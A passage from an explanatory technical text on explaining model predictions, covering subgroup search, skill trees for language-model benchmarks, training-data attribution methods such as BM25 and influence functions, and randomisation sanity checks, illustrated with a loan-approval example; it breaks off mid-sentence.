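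But cohort Shapley gave a high value to zoning for large plots, which the model hardly used, if at all. Areas with such zoning tend to have fewer residents whom the dataset classes as lower-status, and the model does use that attribute.

Mase and colleagues consider this an advantage when auditing a lender for redlining, the practice of denying loans to certain neighbourhoods. An algorithm that never receives an applicant's race can still disadvantage a racial group through other attributes, and cohort Shapley can reveal this. They add that a high value does not prove redlining. Researchers still disagree about whether an unused attribute should ever receive credit.

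The results also depend on what counts as similar. For the Boston data, two values counted as similar if they differed by less than a tenth of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles. With 13 attributes, few areas will match the target on all of them, so some averages may be based on only one or two records. Wider limits would make the cohorts larger but include less similar areas.

To get a global summary, Mase and colleagues square the difference $v(S)$ before applying the Shapley formula, then average over everyone. Without squaring, the positive and negative values would cancel out to zero over the whole dataset. They also note that the method works with true outcomes in place of predictions. The result would then describe the lender's customers rather than its model.

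### Searching all the common subgroups

The analyst may not know in advance which groups to examine. DivExplorer, a tool by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, searches every combination of attribute values that is common enough, such as "under 25 and self-employed". It finds the combinations with the algorithms that data miners use for association rules. For each combination $I$ it computes the divergence, the difference between a statistic $f$ in that group and in the whole dataset $D$:

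$$\Delta_f(I) = f(I) - f(D).$$

The statistic is often an error rate. Pastor and colleagues analyse COMPAS, a secret commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its overall false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it labelled high-risk, was 0.088. Among African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, the rate was 0.308, a divergence of 0.220.

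A search that stops early can miss such groups. The false positive rate was 0.150 for African-American men as a whole, 0.267 for those with more than three prior offences and 0.097 for those with none, so a group's overall rate is a poor guide to the rates within it. Some earlier tools stop dividing a group once the model performs badly enough on it. DivExplorer instead examines every combination above the chosen support, typically in seconds.

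Pastor and colleagues also prove that dividing a numerical attribute into finer bands never hides a divergence. A group's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its parts, so some part must diverge at least as much as the whole. This eases the problem of income cut-offs in concept lattices, but narrower bands contain fewer people, and some may fall below the support threshold.

Listing the combinations requires only the inputs. Choosing which ones to report uses the model's decisions, so that selection belongs to step 3. Calculating error rates also requires true outcomes, which the lender has only for the loans it made, so it can compare refusal rates but not rates of wrongful refusal.

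This kind of search could find the thirty self-employed applicants under 25 if the analyst lowers the support threshold to 0.06% and considers only pairs of attributes. With 20 attributes of five categories each, there are $190 \times 25 = 4{,}750$ pairs of values, which a computer can check easily.

If the analyst tests 4,750 groups at the usual 5% level, chance alone could produce over 200 false alarms even if the model treats every group alike. To measure uncertainty, Pastor and colleagues start by assuming that all rates are equally likely, then update this with the data. If the model refuses 24 of the thirty, the estimated refusal rate is $(24+1)/(30+2) = 0.78$, with a standard deviation of 0.07. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021), a later paper by the same team, reports a $t$ value for each group. Both measures apply to one group at a time, so the analyst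 still has to correct for the number of groups she has searched.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00001. Suppose the model refuses 40% of all applicants. The probability that it would refuse at least 24 of a group of 30 by chance is about 0.000009, just under the limit. The probability of at least 20 refusals is about 0.003, which would be significant in a single test but not after the correction. She could instead search half the file and test a short list of groups on the other half, but each half would contain only about 15 of the 30.

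To explain a group's divergence, Pastor and colleagues use Shapley values to divide it among the group's attributes. For the men in the COMPAS example, prior offences contributed most, followed by race, and sex contributed very little. These contributions describe how errors vary with the attributes, but they do not show that the score uses any of them. To find out whether the lender's model responds to self-employment, the analyst could change "self-employed" to "employed" in the thirty applications and query the model again.

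An analyst will probably also want to explore the groups by hand, since a full search can return thousands of overlapping groups. *Divisi* (2025) presents an interactive tool that re-ranks subgroups and maps their overlaps. In a study with 13 practitioners, the tool helped them find surprising patterns.

### A tree of skills for language models

Questions put to a language model have no columns for age or income, so the analyst has to create the attributes before she can form groups. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, do this for benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Their method builds a tree in four stages:

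1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills have similar lists.
3. K-means divides the questions into clusters, then divides each cluster again, down to single questions. At each division, the method chooses the number of clusters that separates them best.
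4. A language model writes a description of each cluster by summarising the descriptions below it.

The tree does not depend on the evaluated model's answers, so the grouping is at step 1 unless that same model also writes the descriptions. Zeng and colleagues then calculate the model's accuracy at every node. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that requires trigonometry.

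The method lists weaknesses by testing whether accuracy at each node is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a node only if accuracy at its sufficiently large children is also significantly below the threshold. For example, if a model does badly at algebra because of abstract algebra alone, the method reports abstract algebra. The method does not correct for the number of tests, and the paper suggests allowing for this when choosing the threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but does not set a definite limit on how many remain.

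They compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff shows a language model some questions that the evaluated model got right and some that it got wrong, and asks what distinguishes them. QualEval sorts the questions into a single layer of about 20 categories. EvalTree did best in three tests:

- On held-out questions, the evaluated models scored lower on the weaknesses that EvalTree had listed than on those from the other methods.
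- When Zeng and colleagues invented results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses, EvalTree usually recovered them more accurately.
- When they generated extra training questions aimed at the listed weaknesses, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved 2.5 times as much on MATH as with questions about mathematics in general.

TextDiff uses the model's mistakes to propose its groups, yet EvalTree outperformed it. This is some evidence that groups formed from the data alone can be at least as good. But the methods differ in many other ways. For instance, TextDiff uses only a sample of the questions, while EvalTree organises all of them. TextDiff also cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree to find 20 weaknesses on MATH.

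A low score at a node can reflect how people judged the answers rather than a weakness in the model. Zeng and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and compared 64 models at each node. GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models at a node described as inclusive and ethical communication. Reading the questions there showed that many were toxic requests, for which voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

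### Letting the model help draw the regions

Grouping records by their attributes alone tends to put similar applicants together, even when the model gives them different outputs. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, use importance scores to separate such applicants. Their method, R-LOCO, first trains a predictor of the model's output on all the attributes, then one predictor per attribute with that attribute left out. For each record, an attribute's importance is how much worse the prediction gets without it. R-LOCO clusters records with similar importance scores, then uses the average scores in each cluster as the explanation for its members.

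The grouping belongs at step 4 because it uses explanations. However, R-LOCO does not need to query the model, because it can train the predictors on a file of recorded predictions.

Amoukou and Brunel tested it on three formulas for which they knew the right answer. The simplest has six independent attributes, each between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0, \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0. \end{cases}$$

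If $x_6$ is positive, a correct explanation should name $x_3$ and $x_4$. They left out $x_6$ itself when scoring the methods. They also tried a version that clusters the raw inputs, which is the comparison that matters most for an analyst working at step 1. This table gives the share of the truly active attributes that each method identified:

| Method | Simple formula | With curves | With interactions |
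|---|---|---|---|
| One group for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clusters of similar inputs | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Clusters of similar importance scores | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| The true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Clustering on importance scores gave better groups than clustering on inputs for all three formulas, by 2 to 12 percentage points. But clustering on inputs already gave most of the improvement over a single group. With interactions, the two methods did almost equally well, and both were far from the best possible result.

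Their explanation of the difference is not quite right. They calculate the centres of the two true regions among the inputs and argue that these centres would separate records only by $x_6$. That separation would be perfect, since the sign of $x_6$ decides which half of the formula applies. But nothing would lead a clustering algorithm to choose those centres, because all six attributes have the same distribution and only the model's output can show that $x_6$ is special. R-LOCO's regions did split first on the sign of $x_6$.

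SHAP's low scores are weaker evidence against it than they seem. When $x_6$ is positive, SHAP assigns some credit to $x_1$ because its calculation also includes what would happen if $x_6$ were negative. Amoukou and Brunel count this as an error, but a refused applicant might reasonably want to know about both cases, especially if $x_6$ could change.

Importance scores can also miss a boundary that matters. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model whose output is $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative. Measuring importance by squared error gives each attribute the same score in both regions, so clustering cannot separate the regions. The cause is the same as in the employment type example, where dropping the signs hid opposite effects. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding signed differences to the scores.

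A test on two real datasets set the most important attributes to zero and measured how much the model's performance fell. On both datasets, R-LOCO did better than SHAP, LIME and averages over clusters of SHAP values. On California housing data, a method that looks for regions where several explanation methods agree did slightly better than R-LOCO beyond the top three attributes.

A new applicant has no importance scores yet, so R-LOCO must choose a region using only the applicant's attributes. As Amoukou and Brunel write the rule, it adds up the applicant's distances to the members of each cluster and picks the cluster with the smallest total. This favours small clusters. If an applicant is at a distance of 1 from each of the 1,000 people in one cluster and 5 from each of the ten people in another, the totals are 1,000 and 50, so the rule picks the more distant cluster. Dividing each total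 by the size of the cluster would correct this.

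## Explaining a prediction by similar training examples

A lender that refuses a loan application could show the applicant a few past applicants who resemble her. A summary of thousands of explanations would be of little use to her. Similarly, a person who doubts a language model's answer can look at the training documents closest to that answer.

### Nearest neighbours and what to print beside them

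To find an applicant's nearest neighbours, the analyst chooses a distance, measures it from the applicant to every past record, and keeps the $k$ closest. Suppose the lender's model approves anyone with an income of at least 30,000 and a debt ratio of at most 40%. It refuses an applicant who earns 31,000 and has a debt ratio of 42%. If the analyst treats a gap of 10,000 in income as equal to ten percentage points of debt ratio, the distance is

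$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{income gap}}{10{,}000}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{debt ratio gap}}{10}\right)^2}.$$

The three closest borrowers all got loans before the lender adopted the model:

| Income | Debt ratio | Distance | Repaid? | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 42% | 0.20 | No | Refuse |
| 32,000 | 44% | 0.22 | Yes | Refuse |
| 31,000 | 39% | 0.30 | Yes | Approve |

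This selection uses only the inputs (step 1 on the scale), but the analyst still has to decide what to tell the applicant. The analyst could truthfully say that two of the three most similar borrowers repaid, which makes the refusal look unfair, or that the model would refuse two of the three, which makes it look consistent. The third borrower is the most useful to the applicant, because he differs from her only in debt ratio and the model would approve him. Searching only among refused applicants, which would move the selection to step 3, would miss him.

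This doesn't show that the model used these borrowers' records to make its decision. The three records would determine the decision if the model were a nearest-neighbour classifier with the same distance, but for any other model they are only records of similar people.

### Resemblance, evidence and influence

People may read a retrieved example as support for any of three claims:

- It resembles the query. The distance establishes this by itself.
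- It contains evidence for the answer. A person can check this by reading it.
- Training on it changed the answer. Checking this properly means retraining the model without the example.

A training example can resemble the query without supporting the same claim, and it can support a claim without affecting the model's answer. *FASTTRACK* (2024) shows a word-matching search returning a sentence that resembles the query but contradicts it. If a hundred documents state a fact, each is good evidence for it, but removing any one of them will probably not change the model's answer.

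A training passage can also influence a prediction without containing evidence for it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The passage that the paper's method ranked as most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The paper suggests that the model sometimes guesses from associations between names and nationalities.

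Influence functions estimate the third claim without retraining. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's loss on training example $i$, $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient on the query, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the influence of the example is $\mathcal{I}_{\text{test},i} = g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$. A positive value means that giving the example more weight in training would make the model fit the query better. The calculation needs gradients, so it is at step 5. Its main weakness as an explanation is that mislabelled and unusual examples have large gradients, so the same few outliers come up for many queries. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) corrects for this by dividing the score by $\sqrt{\mathcal{I}_{i,i}}$, where $\mathcal{I}_{i,i}$ is the example's influence on itself. For 10,000 test images, the top five examples by ordinary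 influence included only 4,869 different images, compared with about 26,430 after the correction. But the corrected method also finds examples that matter less to the model overall. Removing its top example and retraining a digit classifier changed the model about a tenth as much as removing the top example by ordinary influence.

### Word matching against gradients

For text, the usual method that ignores the model is BM25, a formula from search engines. It scores a document $d$ by the words $t$ that it shares with a query $q$:

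$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \ln\!\left(\frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_t\,(k_1 + 1)}{f_t + k_1\bigl(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{L}\bigr)}.$$

There are $N$ documents, of which $n_t$ contain the word. The word occurs $f_t$ times in document $d$, which has length $|d|$, and the average document length is $\bar{L}$. Typical settings are $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$. Suppose "Curie" appears in four of 1,000 documents and "born" in 200. In a document of average length, one "Curie" adds 5.4 to the score and one "born" adds 1.4. Repeating "born" adds at most 3.5 in total, so a single "Curie" in such a document adds more than any number of repetitions of "born".

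BM25 is at step 1 if the query contains only the question. Researchers usually add an answer to the query, which moves BM25 to step 2 if they add the correct answer and to step 3 if they add the model's answer.

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) compared BM25 with two methods that use the model's internals. One, TracIn, compares the gradients of the query and the training example at several points during training. The other compares the model's internal representations of the two texts. They fine-tuned a language model, mT5, on Wikipedia sentences, then tested the methods on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. A retrieved sentence counted as correct if it stated the fact.

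They made a second dataset on 5,000 invented entities. Each entity had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that queries and documents shared fewer words. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, which would be 100 if the first result were always correct and 50 if the first correct result always came second.

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
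| TracIn | 48.6 | 100.0 |
| Internal representations | 64.3 | 99.6 |

BM25 beat the other two methods on real facts even though the test favoured them. To save computation, they ranked only a shortlist that contained all the correct sentences and a few hundred wrong ones. This advantage makes BM25's loss on invented facts less convincing. The two internal methods may not have been very different from word matching, since both worked best with the model's embedding layer, the one closest to the words themselves. On real facts, TracIn did better (62.4) with gradients from the original training, before the fine-tuning that was supposed to have taught the model those facts.

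### Scoring evidence and influence separately

Chang and colleagues tested the second and third claims separately. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages and tested it on 5,415 factual questions. To measure evidence, they used a second language model to judge whether each retrieved passage supported the correct answer. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten retrieved passages separately and averaged the resulting changes in the probability of the correct answer.

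| Method | Evidence: mean reciprocal rank | Evidence in the top ten | Influence: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar, their own gradient method | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at ranking evidence near the top, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much influence. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

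However, the influence test favours gradient methods. One small training step on a passage changes the model's loss on the question roughly in proportion to the similarity between the passage's gradient and the question's, and gradient methods rank passages by versions of that similarity. The test also takes this step at the end of training, when a passage that taught the model a fact early on may have little effect because the model already predicts it well. The test therefore shows which passages would change the finished model, and these may not be the ones that influenced it during training.

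The Wikipedia test also shows how much a shortlist can inflate a method's score. TRAK, an older gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 with 300 distracting sentences per question and 0.001 with all 19.6 million.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks give conflicting results for BM25, largely because they differ in how many words the query shares with the right documents. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the supporting text, for example Microsoft with Google, to reduce this overlap. With Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 then found 31% of the right documents in its top 50, while the cosine similarity of gradients found 63%. But a baseline called Rep-Sim, which compares the model's internal representations, also found 63%, and the dot product of gradients found only 23%. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that influence methods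 consistently outperform the simpler baselines.

Rep-Sim needs access to the model's internals, and it too can pick the wrong examples because they resemble the right ones. When Jiao and colleagues used it to find toxic examples hidden in the training data, it scored 0.989 out of 1 with the same model. Its score fell to 0.585 after they added safe examples in a similar style, such as refusals to answer toxic requests.

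Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for BM25 in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They taught a small language model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so the model could only have learned them from the researchers' documents. In one version, they added short decoys worded like the query but about something else. In another task, the model learned rules for sorting objects into queues. The table shows the share of a fact's documents that each method ranked at the top. EK-FAC is a widely used approximation of influence functions.

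| Method | Functions | Functions with decoys | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Rep-Sim | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| EK-FAC, corrected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Gradient dot product, corrected | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

BM25 did so well because the function's unusual name, or the rule's particular words, appeared in both the query and the right documents. Yu and colleagues treat this overlap as a shortcut that future benchmarks should remove.

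They made two corrections to the gradient methods. The usual training loss multiplies each word's gradient by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the word. A fact to which the model gives a probability of 99% therefore contributes a hundredth of what it otherwise would. The first correction removes this factor. The second scores a document by its ten highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words) instead of averaging over all of its roughly 240 tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the fact.

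On the real facts from Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark, they also tested influence directly by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. The largest deletion lowered accuracy by 30% with ordinary EK-FAC and 46% with the corrected version. Retraining gives better evidence for the third claim than one extra step of training does. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes another gradient method and reports that it finds more influential text than TrackStar, BM25 or Gecko.

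Gradient methods still need far more computation. BM25 ranked 5,000 documents in about six seconds on an ordinary processor, while the job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores took 39 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

An analyst who switches to BM25 to save money should expect a different list of documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, internal states, separate embedding models or shared words. Methods of the same type produced moderately similar rankings of the training data, but agreement between types was low and depended on the task.

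### OLMoTrace: exact matches in trillions of words

OLMoTrace searches for a stricter kind of resemblance, in which a passage of the model's response appears word for word in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data. For the largest of these models, that is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The system works in five steps:

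1. Find every stretch of the response that appears in the training data and is not part of a longer match. Matches cannot run past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match, and keep the matches with the lowest products. These tend to be long or to contain rare words. The number kept is 5% of the response's length, or 23 matches for a typical response of 458 tokens.
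3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the response as the query.

The first step is fast because the system sorts the data in advance. Its index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the response, the program looks up where the response from that word onward would fall in this order. The entry just before or just after that place must contain the longest match, so one search is enough. The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds per response on average.

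The search uses the model's response but not its weights, which puts it at step 3. It does require the full training data, which most companies keep secret.

A match proves that the training data contains those exact words. Liu and colleagues warn users against treating the matching document as the cause of the output, as supporting evidence or as a citation. In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data. The user still has to open the document to check whether it is reliable and whether the sentence means the same thing in context. The model may also have learned the fact from other pages that word it differently.

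Exact matching misses those other pages, and even small changes can make it fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupts the match.

Matches may also occur in parts of a response that matter less to the user. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the matched tokens in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. A short decision has few words to match, so this is weak evidence that the model decided independently of its training data.

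### Whether the examples help people

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested nearest neighbours on 320 members of the public, compared with four men in the MMD-critic pilot. Participants saw a photograph, an image classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, then decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most to the classifier, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. Each participant answered 30 scored questions with one kind of explanation. The label was wrong for two thirds of the images in the pool, and half of those were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the classifier.

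| Extra information | Correct, everyday objects and animals | Correct, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Nearest neighbours helped most with everyday images. In one case, the classifier had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the training images showed that lorikeets have different colouring. A small follow-up with machine learning researchers had a similar result. The six who saw neighbours were correct 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps.

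People did worse on dog breeds when shown neighbours than when given no explanation. The harm seems to have come from the adversarial images, whose neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the real one and so encouraged people to accept the wrong label. On unaltered photographs, weighted to match the original dataset, people shown neighbours were right 82.9% of the time, the best result of any method and slightly better than the classifier alone (81.1%). This suggests that the main risk for a lender is neighbours that make a wrong decision look reasonable.

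This study gives little evidence about examples chosen from the data alone, because Nguyen and colleagues measured similarity with the classifier's own internal features (step 5) and took neighbours only from the class it had predicted. The features came from the layer that had worked best of the four they compared in a pilot study. Every participant, including those given no explanation, saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question. The benefit might come from choosing similar images, or partly from seeing six images instead of three.

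The nearest examples are not always the most informative. Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, explain models that score how similar two things are, such as patients or sentences. Their method finds other pairs that have about the same score and differ in a similar way, even if the subject is different. For two sentences about fishing companies, one of which gives more context, it finds two about Singapore's trade, one of which also gives more context. The method also favours a varied set of pairs. If the model scores two patients as similar, and also scores pairs with the same illnesses but different incomes as similar, income is probably not the reason. The search uses the model's scores, so it is at step 3. Ramamurthy and colleagues report that analogies did better than nearby examples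 in a user study.

As in the MMD-critic pilot, participants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues could succeed by learning about the data, such as what lorikeets look like, without learning anything about the model. People also did about as well with the heatmap made without the classifier as with GradCAM, which suggests the same problem. To find out whether neighbours explain the lender's model, the analyst could show loan officers new applications and ask them to predict the model's decisions. One group would see each applicant's nearest neighbours, and the other would see the same number of random past applicants, in both cases with the model's decisions. If both groups predicted equally well, showing similar applicants would have been no more helpful than showing random ones.

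## Testing whether the explanation is faithful to the model

An explanation computed from the data alone stays the same whatever model the lender uses, which provably limits how faithful it can be to that model.

### The two-model bound

Suppose the explanation $E$ is a set of rules that predicts a decision for every applicant. Let $d(f, g)$ be the share of applicants for whom models $f$ and $g$ decide differently. Whenever the two models disagree about an applicant, $E$ must disagree with at least one of them. Therefore

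$$d(f,g) \le d(f,E) + d(E,g), \quad\text{so}\quad \max\{d(f,E),\, d(E,g)\} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(f,g).$$

The left-hand part is the triangle inequality, and the argument works for any other distance that obeys it. If the lender replaces its model with one that decides 20% of applications differently, rules drawn from the data alone stay the same, so they must mispredict at least one of the two models on at least 10% of applications.

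The bound is small when both models are accurate, which is why rules from the data often score well. Suppose the rules and the model each correctly predict what happened to 90% of borrowers. The triangle inequality guarantees that they agree on at least 80% of borrowers. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 82%, because both are right about 81% and both are wrong about 1%. The analyst could get this score without learning anything about the model except its accuracy. With independent errors, the rules would agree with the model on only about 10% of the borrowers it gets wrong.

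Two models can also agree about every record while using different attributes. Suppose the past applicants with low incomes are exactly those with four credit cards. One model refuses people with low incomes, and another refuses people with four cards. A correct explanation gives all the credit to income for the first model, written (1, 0), and all of it to cards for the second, written (0, 1). The absolute differences between these add up to 2, so any single explanation has an error of at least 1 for one of the models. Splitting the credit equally gives an error of exactly 1 for both. Both models made the same recorded decisions, so the analyst has to query altered applications, such as one with a low income and two cards.

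### What fifty records can miss

If an analyst chooses records from the data and then queries the model, the bound applies only to pairs of models that answer all her queries identically, because her explanation changes when the answers do. Her remaining risk is that the model may behave differently on inputs she didn't query.

Suppose the model decides sensibly for 99% of applicants and fails for the other 1%, or 500 of the 50,000. If she explains fifty random applicants, the probability of missing all 500 failures is

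$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

She would need 299 random applicants for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If she finds none among fifty, she can rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence.

Choosing typical records can raise or lower this risk, depending on where the failures are. Suppose she draws her fifty applicants at random from the more typical half of the file:

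| Where the 500 failures are | Failure rate in the typical half | Probability of missing them all |
|---|---|---|
| All among typical applicants | 2% | 0.36 |
| Spread evenly | 1% | 0.61 |
| All among unusual applicants | 0% | 1 |

Optimising for typical records therefore makes coverage worse when the model fails mainly on unusual ones. There is some reason to expect such failures, since models often give unreliable predictions for records unlike their training data (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining any black box model using real data*).

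Reusing the same fifty applicants every quarter makes successive models easier to compare, but if those fifty miss the failures once, they will miss them every time. The probability that four fresh random draws of fifty would all miss them is only 0.13. The analyst could keep some applicants fixed for comparison and replace the rest each quarter.

### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to detect explanations that don't depend on the model, and applied them to saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output.

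"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The model randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The data randomisation test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it cannot explain what the network learned.

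Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed the model randomisation test. Its maps hardly changed when all the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in an image without using a model or training data. An edge detector is at step 1 on the scale of access, but its pictures can look like convincing explanations.

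For another method, Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After randomisation, the maps still looked similar to the originals, and ranking the pixels by absolute value often gave a similar order. When the researchers ranked the pixels by signed value instead, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that Guided BackProp may have failed the test because of the images. In a picture of one handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one could reasonably produce the same map. They designed tasks for which the correct maps would differ. In one, each image combined an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. Guided BackProp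 and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test conflicts with another measure of faithfulness. They blurred parts of each image and checked whether the network's output changed most where the saliency map had the highest values. Guided BackProp did much better than plain gradients on this measure, the reverse of the randomisation result.

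Binder and colleagues warn against using the randomisation test as the only criterion for choosing a method, for two reasons. First, a map of pure noise scores very well because its values before and after randomisation are unrelated, and the gradients of deep networks resemble noise. Second, randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them cannot make the lake matter, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation.

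Neither criticism is a reason to accept an explanation that never uses the model. The test remains in use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, describes it as suitable for any type of explanation that researchers can compare for similarity. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of remote-sensing images, uses a newer version that measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when all the model's weights are randomized. This should deal with the problem of noise, since a map of pure noise is equally complex before and after randomization.

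### Randomisation tests for similar examples

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) applied the model randomisation test to methods that explain a prediction by showing similar training examples. Each method ranked the training examples by relevance to a test instance, once using a trained model and once using a randomised one, and the test measured the rank correlation between the two. A correlation near 0 means the ranking depends on the model. Distances between raw inputs don't use the model, so their correlation is exactly 1 and they always fail.

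They added two tests of whether an explanation would seem plausible to users. In the identical class test, the top example should belong to the class that the model predicted. For the identical subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two larger ones and trained a model on those. The top example should then come from the same original class as the test instance. They used six datasets of images, text and tables, with 500 test instances in each run. The table gives some of the average success rates:

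| How the method measures similarity | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance between last-layer representations | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence functions with the *RelatIF* correction | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
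| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine. Influence functions passed the randomisation test but did worse than raw distances on the other two tests, because they are biased towards examples with large gradients. An explanation can therefore depend on the model and still be poor.

The gradient cosine has an advantage in the identical class test, however, because the gradient of a training example depends on its label. For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that one factor in the score is never negative when the example's label matches the prediction, but can be negative when it doesn't. An analyst using raw distances could get a perfect score on this test by searching only among examples of the predicted class. The subclass test is fairer in this respect, and the gap between the gradient cosine and raw distances is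 much smaller there.

Raw distances fail the randomisation test because they do not depend on the model, which is why the analyst chose them. The failure would matter if she claimed that the model treats these borrowers as similar. If she prints the model's decision beside each borrower, randomising the model changes the decisions but not the choice of borrowers, so the explanation as a whole depends on the model.

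### Four sanity tests of the lattice method

Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah, whose lattice rules gave credit to legs in a model that ignores them, also report that their method passes four sanity tests. For these tests, they wrote a model by hand. It has four attributes, each a whole number from −5 to 5, and predicts class 1 if

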